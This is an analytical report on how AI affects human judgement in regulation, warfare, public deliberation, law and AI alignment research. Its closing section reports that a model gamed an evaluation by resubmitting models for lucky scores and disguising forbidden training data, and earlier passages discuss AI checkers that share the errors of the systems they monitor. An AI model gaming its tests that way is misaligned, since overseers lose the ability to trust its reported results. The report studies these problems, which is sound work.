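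He names four things that become scarce instead. One is verified signal, meaning claims that somebody has tested or reproduced. A well-argued report used to be evidence of a competent author, but it no longer is when plausible writing takes little effort to produce. Broughel fears the same will happen in public consultations. Another of the four is authentic provenance, a reliable record of which model, data, prompts and human decisions produced a result.

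Legitimacy is the standing that gives people reason to accept a decision. Lovén compares it to a shared stock that an institution depletes by issuing AI-drafted rulings nobody has checked. His last scarcity, integration capacity, is the amount of AI judgement a community will tolerate before it stops treating an institution's decisions as authoritative. He suggests estimating it from how often people dissent, or how many choose a human-only service when an institution offers one.

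Both papers argue that the effort needed to produce plausible answers is falling faster than the effort needed to check them, and both want better records of how AI systems produce their output. They disagree about what would happen if checking became easy. In the economists' model, an organisation with the resources to check everything could safely automate everything AI does well. Lovén argues that people might still reject a flawless ruling because they would not accept a machine's authority to make it. His paper is an opinion piece and measures none of the four scarcities, so it doesn't show how close any institution is to that point.

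Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, thinks writers on this subject disagree partly because they use "judgement" for different activities. He uses "evaluation" to mean scoring an option against a stated criterion, which machines increasingly do with few resources. Deciding which criteria matter, and whether the evidence justifies committing the organisation, may still take a lot of them. A model could rank 40 possible pesticide restrictions in seconds by their effect on managed honeybee colonies, but the board would still have to decide whether wild bees should count too.

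### AI that checks AI

An obvious reply to both papers is that AI can do the checking. Hill's example is Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe AI announced in September 2026. Jev returns a decision and a probability instead of text, and the company reports that it is much faster and cheaper than the language models it was compared with. Hill treats this as a vendor's claim. If checks become that cheap, an organisation that now checks one transaction in ten could check them all.

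Using AI to choose which cases staff review could increase their work. Suppose staff now read 1,000 of the 10,000 files an office receives. If an AI system reads all 10,000 and refers 15 per cent to staff, they will read 1,500, but if it refers 2 per cent, they will read only 200. Whoever sets the threshold for referral also decides which cases staff see.

An AI checker may share the mistakes of the system it checks, which is a harder problem. Suppose one AI system makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and a second catches 90 per cent of the errors it can notice. If it can notice all of them, ten remain. If neither system can notice 50 of them, 55 remain. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because the organisation appears to be checking more of its work while the shared errors go through.

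Hill cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models judged three sets of language problems. The models came from seven families, yet together they supplied only about as much information as two independent judges. A standard formula gives a sense of how much overlap that takes. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging n judges is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

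independent ones. With nine judges, a correlation of about 0.44 is enough to reduce them to two. The result may differ on other tasks, and two independent checks are still better than one. But a program that compared the regulator's residue figures with the laboratory's original records would probably add more than a tenth model reading the same summary.

Another approach is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides while a less capable judge decides who is right. Margondai and colleagues report that debate raised judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent in experiments where the debaters had information the judges lacked. In other settings the gains shrank or disappeared. Debate may therefore help a board member who hasn't read the evidence more than one who has read it but finds it hard to weigh.

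### A break-even test

Simple arithmetic can show when checked advice is better than deciding by hand. Let H be the hours a person needs to decide without AI, h the chance that the person gets it wrong, and L the loss from a wrong decision, expressed in hours of work so that everything is in the same unit. Deciding by hand then has an expected cost of

H + hL.

With AI, the person spends C hours checking the advice. The AI system is wrong with probability e, and the person catches a share d of its errors. A caught error sends the person back to decide by hand, which takes H hours, and a missed one costs L. The expected cost is

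C + edH + e(1 − d)L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decision takes ten hours by hand and AI advice takes two hours to check. The person is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and each mistake loses 1,000 hours. Deciding by hand then takes an average of 60 hours, made up of 10 for the decision and 50 lost to mistakes. If the person catches half of the AI's errors, the average falls to 52.5 hours, made up of 2 for checking, 0.5 for redoing the decisions that were caught and 50 lost to the errors that were missed. The organisation should then use the AI. If the person catches only a fifth, missed errors lose 80 hours and the total is 82.2. The organisation would then lose time by using the AI, even though each decision took little more than two hours instead of ten. The two methods break even when the person catches about 42 per cent of the AI's errors.

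For minor decisions, the catch rate hardly matters. If a mistake loses 20 hours, deciding by hand takes 11 hours and using checked advice takes 3.8, including the expected loss from mistakes, even when the person catches only a fifth of the AI's errors. As the stakes rise, the hours saved matter less, and the choice depends more on whether the rate of errors the checker misses, e(1 − d), is lower than the person's own error rate. With the error rates in this example, the checker of a very high-stakes decision would have to catch more than half of the AI's errors for checked advice to be the better choice.

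A more accurate AI system changes the result. If it were wrong only 5 per cent of the time, like the person, checking its advice would take fewer hours than deciding by hand, counting expected losses, even if the check caught no errors. If it were wrong once in 500 decisions, a perfect two-hour check would save slightly less than two hours of expected loss, so the organisation would do better to accept the advice unchecked. But the organisation would first have to check many decisions to learn that the error rate was that low.

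The test makes AI advice look better than it is in two ways. It assumes that people who catch an error then decide correctly by hand. Allowing for their usual 5 per cent error rate raises the break-even point to about 45 per cent. It also assumes that checkers never reject good advice. If they reject one correct answer in ten and decide those cases by hand as well, the break-even point rises to about 50 per cent.

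The test's inputs, e and d, have no definite values for ethical judgements. When board members disagree about how much farm income a bee colony is worth, no agreed fact makes the AI's answer wrong. A member can check whether the advice follows from her own values, but she first has to work out what they are, which may take as long as deciding.

### How many errors people catch

The closest thing to a measure of how often people catch bad AI advice comes from radiology. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Their accuracy was roughly 80 per cent, but it fell to between 20 and 45 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite having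 evidence that should lead one to reject it.

If we count radiologists who answered correctly despite a wrong suggestion as having caught the error, d is between 0.2 and 0.45 in these figures. Only readers at the top of that range would pass the 42 per cent mark in the invented example. The comparison is rough, because reading an image is very different from spending two hours on a policy paper. There is more to check in a policy paper, but the AI system also has more room to be persuasive.

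People also reject good advice. In another experiment in the same review, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Access to GPT-4 hardly helped doctors on a test of diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Doctors with access scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for doctors without it.

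The largest synthesis of such experiments, by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, pooled 106 of them. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when they were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

A careful reviewer can make an AI system's results worse. If the system gets 90 of 100 cases right, and the reviewer corrects four of its ten errors but wrongly overrules eight of its correct answers, only 86 of the final answers will be right. Most of the pooled experiments used simple systems that predate today's language models, and their results varied enormously, so the averages may not apply now. A person checking a newer model still has to know when to overrule it, and the rarer the model's errors, the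 easier it is for the reviewer to introduce more errors than they fix.

Better AI can also make people less careful. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which recruiters given a high-quality AI system examined applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. Suppose an improved model cuts the error rate from 10 to 8 per cent, but its users relax and catch a fifth of the errors instead of half. The share of decisions with an uncaught error then rises from 5 to 6.4 per cent. People who watch for rare failures become less attentive the longer they do it.

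Users also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a randomised trial, 16 experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since, but an organisation that asks its staff how long checking takes may still get the wrong answer.

Governments often rely on human checkers anyway. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are largely unable to do the oversight required. He added that the policies can make flawed systems look acceptable and give the public a false sense of security. The experiments mostly support him, although few of them gave reviewers much time, training or independent evidence. Policies that gave reviewers all three might work better than those he examined.

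### Review under load

An AI system at work can keep producing cases for people to review, whereas reviewers in an experiment see a fixed number. Military targeting is the most serious example. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps American forces find targets, which people then approve. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that American officers using Maven once passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine in a day.

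The pace in Iran was higher. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, ten times what was possible before Maven. That is about one every 86 seconds. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon's chief AI officer gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down.

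These intervals don't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many officers can work at once and planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war. If 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, but less than six minutes at 5,000 a day, or one every 17 seconds. To keep the time per target constant, an army has to increase the number of reviewers in proportion to the number of targets its software produces.

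One officer in Manson's book described approving Maven's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been right to, because the software had improved since its early use in Somalia, when more than half of its detections were wrong. But someone who approves everything that quickly would probably approve wrong detections too, and the approval record would look the same whether the detections were right or wrong.

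On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. According to Al-Monitor, the school's building was once part of a military complex. An out-of-date record could have misled analysts with or without AI, so the strike is not clear evidence of hurried review. If the record was the cause, more time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look for newer evidence, because anyone who checked the target against the same record would have approved it.

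Some people who worked on Maven believed it would spare civilians by identifying them more reliably than people do. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after the US introduced AI there, though other changes in the fighting could explain the increase.

Even if officers checked every target perfectly, they would not be checking the strategy. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Former officials told him that the systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".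 An officer can confirm that a building is a missile depot, but approving targets one at a time involves no strategic judgement about whether destroying 13,000 of them will make Iran give way.

### What improves checking

Few remedies have measured effects. Margondai and colleagues combined simulations with data from 557 people who make decisions in organisations, and found that features explaining how an AI system works helped users match their trust to its reliability. The same features made some users feel less in control, depending on their personality. Better-matched trust should help users catch more errors, but the finding concerns trust rather than errors caught, and the researchers are reporting on their own work.

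The recruiters did better with an imperfect AI system, which suggests that people stay alert when they expect mistakes. An organisation could try to keep its reviewers alert without buying a worse model by planting known errors among the real advice and counting how many they catch. Margondai and colleagues recommend this as an audit. It would also give a rough estimate of the missing number in the break-even test. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 40 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 54 per cent. A benefits office could plant hundreds of errors to get a better estimate, but a regulator that makes a dozen major decisions a year could not. The errors the regulator knew how to plant might also be easier to spot than the ones its model actually makes.

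Other proposals are further from being tested. Catalini and colleagues want companies to pay for the harm their AI systems cause, which would give them a reason to spend more on checks. They also suggest tamper-proof records of how a system produced its output, and simulated practice for junior staff who no longer learn from routine work. They base their case for these measures on the model. Vaccaro's results suggest instead that people should decide the cases they are better at and leave the rest to AI. That requires knowing in advance who is better at which cases, and this is easier to know for mammograms than for treaties.

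An organisation could also reverse the roles, so that a person decides first and AI checks the decision. Hill proposes experiments on whether people judge better before they have seen a machine's assessment. In the invented example, if the person and the AI answered a yes-or-no question and made their errors independently, they would disagree 14 per cent of the time and both be wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. If another ten hours of work always settled a disagreement correctly, the expected total would be 16.4 hours (10 for the person's decision, 1.4 for settling disagreements and 5 for losses when both are wrong), compared with a total of 60 if the person decided alone.

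That is the most favourable case. The extra work would have to settle about 69 per cent of disagreements correctly for the arrangement to beat deciding by hand, and errors that the person and the AI shared would reduce its advantage. But for a decision as serious as a pesticide ban, this may be a better use of AI than asking it for advice and checking the answer. All of the gain would come from avoiding mistakes, since each decision would take slightly longer than without AI.

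## Who may decide: collective deliberation, law and responsibility

Even if AI judgement were excellent and easy to check, the pesticide regulator would still have to decide who gets a say in the ban and who is responsible if it goes wrong. AI can help growers and beekeepers find out what they agree on, which gives them a larger say without making the decision for them.

### The Habermas Machine

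The best-known experiment of this kind used the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments testing the system with 5,734 adults in the UK, mostly in groups of five. The groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but their members never spoke to one another.

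Each participant starts by privately writing a short opinion, usually with reasons. A language model reads the opinions and drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. Another model uses each participant's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the leading statements. The participants rank these themselves and write private critiques of the winner. The system then drafts revised statements based on the critiques, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the winning statements from before and after the critiques. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

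The simulated election doesn't protect minorities by itself. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as an example of how to count the votes. If one statement would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, this method always selects it. Suppose three people want an outright ban on the pesticide and two want a ban with compensation for small growers. A draft calling for an outright ban will win by three votes to two against one that offers compensation, however strongly the two object.

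The critiques give the minority another chance to influence the statement. In the experiments, minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. The researchers compared the texts and estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest advantage over amateurs. A professional mediator might have done better. The AI's statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative,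 but saw no difference in how fairly the AI and human statements summarised the group's opinions.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a proposal, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person joining the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the effect is about the same as one person changing sides in every fifth discussion. Agreement did not change in other groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. It seemed to rise similarly when participants preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the use of a machine.

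The system wrote its statements in seconds, whereas human mediators needed several minutes. But people still had to read, write and rank, and *Habermolt* points out that these steps now limit how fast such deliberation can go. Including more people might bring a larger saving. Tessler and colleagues think the method could in theory work for groups of hundreds, though they tested none larger than five.

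*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that high rankings cannot show whether people reasoned their way to agreement or found a wording they could all accept. Growers and beekeepers could both endorse a statement that the regulator should "protect bees while supporting farmers" and still disagree about whether anyone may spray in May. Participants did change their positions, which is some evidence against this objection, but people can change their minds without weighing the reasons. A better test would be to ask participants, before and after deliberating, to give the other side's best argument.

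Another objection is that the system wrongly aims for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think people should steer deliberation towards consensus. In response to a similar worry, Tessler and colleagues say that a group statement can also record a disagreement fairly. Such a statement would still be useful to the regulator's board, which needs to know where growers and beekeepers differ.

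The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who reflected the UK's population. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and the system cannot check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may end up agreeing on something false.

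Using AI in public deliberation may discourage some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, which found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. If those people stay away, a consultation could reach more people but collect a narrower range of views.

### Consultations in Kentucky, California and London

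Local governments have tried related tools on real questions. In February 2025, Warren County in Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green, asked people what they wanted there over the next 25 years. The county's leader, Doug Gorman, said that a town hall meeting might attract 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. PBS reported that nearly 8,000 people took part in the 2025 exercise in about a month and cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas.

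A Google tool called Sensemaker sorted the 3,940 ideas into topics within minutes. The project team estimated that this saved 28 days of work, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas*. The county has since used the results to seek federal money for its riverfront. But in April 2026, more than a year after voting closed, the county's planning initiative, BG 2050 (2026), was still fitting them into a plan for the 2027 cycle.

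More than half of the ideas won the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. BG 2050 found opinion more mixed on rent regulation and on transport projects that would need large tax rises. People can agree that a town needs cheaper housing and still disagree about who should pay for it, and deciding who pays takes most of the judgement.

In a six-month process, California used a platform called Engaged California to ask survivors of the January 2025 Los Angeles fires how to rebuild. Nearly 8,000 people had signed up by July, according to the California Governor's Office (2025), but a newspaper article by Marino and Weinberg says more than 900 took part. Policy and disaster experts used generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into 19 options, on which participants cast 3,977 votes, or about 209 per option.

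Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* lists what officials have done about the five priorities in the resulting plan. One priority was burying power lines, but the governor had already signed an order to speed that up in March 2025, before the vote. Marino and Weinberg write that the plan is visibly shaping decisions. But Weinberg works for the Carnegie Endowment, a partner in the project, and officials might have done much of this without the plan.

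In London, Camden Council ran a consultation on adult social care from 22 September 2025 to 11 March 2026. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, published by Demos, the think tank that led the trial, reports that more than 1,200 residents answered an opening question. Then 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough's population, discussed adult social care in three online sessions. The organisers put the resulting ideas to the wider public before the smaller group drew its conclusions. In part of the sessions people could hear but not see one another, and several said they would have preferred video. Council staff later recommended that a scrutiny committee note the findings, a step that does not commit the council to act on them.

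In all three places, officials kept the power to decide. AI helped sort the comments faster, but the consultations still took months because people needed time to respond and officials needed time to use the responses.

Faster sorting of comments can also lose unusual views. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold these into a general category such as "community impact". A random check of 100 comments would include only about two of them, so the checkers could easily miss the error. Weinberg proposes showing participants how the system classified their comments and letting them report mistakes. That would help the people who wrote in, if officials had the staff to handle their corrections.

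### Consent

A government could avoid the wait by using AI to predict people's views instead of asking them. The Habermas Machine already predicts how participants will rank its drafts, and *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. If the predictions were good enough, the regulator could finish its 30-day consultation in an afternoon.

The growers could reply that they should share in making any rule they have to obey. The political philosopher David Estlund answers anyone who claims to know best by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat but has no right to make the patient eat it. On this view, even perfect judgement would not give an AI system the right to impose its decisions on people.

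People already live under many decisions they had no part in making. In most countries, voters do not choose the judges or the officials who set interest rates. They generally accept this because an elected parliament created those offices and can abolish them. A parliament could also pass a law letting an AI system set pesticide rules. Growers would then have consented to the system about as much as they have to the current regulator.

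The strength of this reply depends on what parliament hands over. If the law requires the system to keep winter colony losses below 15 per cent at the lowest possible cost to growers, parliament has made the main value judgement itself and can change the target next year. If the law requires the system to do whatever is best, parliament has decided almost nothing. As with any proposal to hand moral choices to AI, parliament may also be unable to take the power back from a far more capable system.

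Consent matters for practical reasons too. If legitimacy becomes as scarce as Lovén expects, growers who had no say in a ban may be more likely to ignore it, and the regulator will need more inspectors. A random sample of growers and beekeepers could give the others some share in the decision without delaying it for long, and organised campaigns could not flood it the way they can flood an open consultation. But a grower outside the sample might reasonably object that the 41 strangers in it did not consent on her behalf.

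### Responsibility

When a decision goes wrong, the people it harms want someone who can explain it, put it right and, if necessary, lose a job or go to prison. Nobody can punish a language model in a way that would satisfy them, so many people conclude that a human has to sign every serious decision.

But the signature may only move the blame to someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone, but not the company. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages.

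An official who signs 240 AI-drafted refusals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. Punishing her for a mistake would do little to prevent the next one, because a more careful official would have fallen behind.

The law could instead hold the organisation responsible. In many countries, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products, even if no employee was careless. If a public body had to pay for wrong refusals in the same way, it would have a reason to give its officials fewer cases or buy a better system. This weakens the argument that a person must make each decision, since an organisation can answer for a decision that no individual made.

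Compensation does not replace every kind of accountability. The family of someone killed in a mistaken air strike may want to know who chose the target and why, and they would not learn that from a payment by the army or its software supplier. A named person can give them that answer, but it is fair to blame that person only if they had the time and evidence to assess the strike and the power to refuse it.

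### Moral deference

A board member might keep her vote and her responsibility but still take all her moral opinions from AI. Suppose a system tells her that wild bees matter for their own sake, and she believes it because the system is usually right. Philosophers such as Alison Hills argue that even if her belief is true, she lacks an understanding of why it is true. She cannot explain it to the growers or tell whether moths also matter for their own sake.

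David Enoch, another philosopher, replies that refusing to defer can be self-indulgent. Suppose the system is right on 90 of 100 moral questions and the board member on 80. If she insists on her own judgement, she will make ten more wrong decisions. Growers or beekeepers will suffer for them, and her own moral understanding may not be worth that much to anyone else.

Enoch's reply works only if she knows that the system is more reliable, which is hard to establish on moral questions. If she has good reason to trust it, she could follow its advice now and work through the reasons before the next case. This would move some of her deliberation to a time when nobody is waiting for it. Doing this would be unwise for an irreversible decision, because she might find out too late that the reasons were bad.

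### When it matters that people decide

These arguments have little force where only the result matters. If a machine could detect pesticide residues perfectly, a chemist who insisted on testing by hand would only cause delay.

Other decisions serve their full purpose only if people make them. Suppose an AI system could correctly predict every vote in an election. Cancelling the election would save months and put the same party in power, but the voters would not have chosen their government. Similarly, a governor who pardons a prisoner shows mercy on the public's behalf and takes the political risk. If a program released the same prisoner by applying a formula, nobody would have shown mercy.

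A criminal verdict is a harder case because it is partly a finding of fact and partly a public condemnation. Suppose juries wrongly convict 50 of every 1,000 innocent defendants, and a machine would convict only 10. Keeping the jury so that citizens are judged by other citizens would convict 40 more innocent people. A court could avoid that choice by convicting only when both the jury and the machine found the defendant guilty. If their errors were independent, about one innocent defendant in 2,000 would be convicted. More guilty people would also go free, so the public would have to decide whether fewer wrongful convictions justified that.

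One way to sort such cases is to ask whether people would still object to a machine's decision after learning that it was correct. They might object only because the machine is unfamiliar, as passengers distrusted the first lifts without operators. But if people still objected after years of good results, the regulator would have reason to think that they care who decides. It could then automate its forecasts of colony losses and leave the board to decide how much income small growers should lose.

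### What the law requires

Most laws on automated decisions protect individuals, such as loan applicants or workers facing dismissal. They would not stop the regulator from using AI to write a general pesticide ban, although other rules limit how far officials may delegate powers that a legislature has given them.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court of Justice treats this as a ban in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the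 person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rules by paying an employee to approve whatever the computer recommends. In December 2023 the Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated credit scores and banks decided whether to lend, so it was unclear whether SCHUFA had made any decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on a finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that under a narrower reading, the agency could have avoided the rules by calling its score mere preparation.

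Under the ruling, it matters what people actually do with a score. European regulators' guidance also requires more than a token gesture of human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An organisation that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore needs real human judgement, which is hard to prove from outcomes alone. A bank that follows the score in 98 cases out of 100 may have careless staff or very accurate scores. Planting known errors among the scores would help the bank tell which.

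The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The general restriction now covers only significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For most other significant decisions, an organisation may let a machine decide if the organisation tells the people affected and gives them a way to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so having someone approve the machine's result without considering it should not be enough. But an organisation that lacks this involvement usually has to offer a review rather than stop automating the decisions. If one refused applicant in twenty asks for a review, no one has to look at the other nineteen cases.

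Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

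Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that a person be able to step in, not that they reconsider every case. Green's review of oversight policies suggests that many overseers would not notice when they should step in. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges but must not replace them in making the final decision.

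California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2027, requires more human work in each case. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the person cannot corroborate the system's output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on such a system.

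The law does not define "primarily", so employers and workers will probably fight over its meaning in court. The law also lets the reviewer use the same data as the machine. If a faulty clock records a punctual worker as late, a manager who checks only the clock's records will confirm the mistake.

Newsom had vetoed a wider bill in 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would also have covered hiring and promotion (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). The new law leaves those decisions out, so it does not stop an employer from letting AI reject a job applicant without human review.

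Even for dismissals, the law requires a check on the evidence more than a judgement about what the worker deserves. A manager could confirm from reliable records that a driver was late nine times, and dismiss him without asking whether that justified dismissal. Another new California law comes closer to protecting human judgement. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace the judgement of a licensed professional, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. To check compliance, an inspector would have to look at how long a clinic's doctors spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the AI.

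## Decisions about AI alignment

Some decisions that AI developers make about their systems affect whether those systems will pursue the aims people intend. Redwood Research expects that developers in a race will hand such decisions to AI, while Wei Dai hopes AI will advise them to pause.

AI developers make five kinds of decisions about alignment: how to run experiments that someone has already specified, what to study next, whether the evidence shows that a system is safe, whether to release the system or pause work on it, and what values it should have.

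### Experiments with a known target

AI has become very good at doing research that people have already defined. In one benchmark, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark 15 months later.

Improving on published work is harder. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in smaller models. The faults included sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks, which are tricks that disguise a harmful request. For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small model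 for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the copies shared their findings before trying again.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. If a model resists 40 per cent of jailbreaks before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method has achieved half of the possible improvement (30 of 60 percentage points). Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n results and takes the nth root. Three results of 0.5 give 0.5, but results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 give 0, so one test without improvement reduces the whole score to 0. The researchers also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

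For all ten faults, Claude's highest-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a test Claude had never seen. Most of the gains persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

To compare Claude with people, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced AI safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, Claude's best method outscored the best human idea, and Claude took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human score.

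Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing test results, while Claude could learn from each result and try again. Claude's score was also the best of about 150, and test scores vary partly by chance. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it was. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, so there was little to beat. On the other four, Claude needed 8.6 hours on average.

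Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. At those rates, five copies working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours, although this leaves out the cost of the chips that trained the models. A developer could therefore let Claude search for promising methods and pay people to refine them, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

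People did a lot of the work before Claude started. They chose the ten faults, selected and validated the tests, and wrote rules against cheating. Claude broke those rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Mostly it resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but sometimes it disguised forbidden training data. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases of cheating, and it may have missed tricks that it would also have overlooked in its own work.

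In an early test of AI improving a more capable successor, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the same ten faults in an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The result is encouraging for Redwood's hope that each generation could improve the next. But the score covers only the faults Sonnet was trying to fix, and the unfinished model had already had some training relevant to alignment.

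### Choosing what to study

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The model had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for its own running costs and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed its work as they would any conference submission.

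The model did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Its first ideas closely resembled theirs. It then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. In both projects it dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. It left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

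The model sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance. They also raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The model responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. AI could therefore recognise that the work was poor but could not work out how to fix it.

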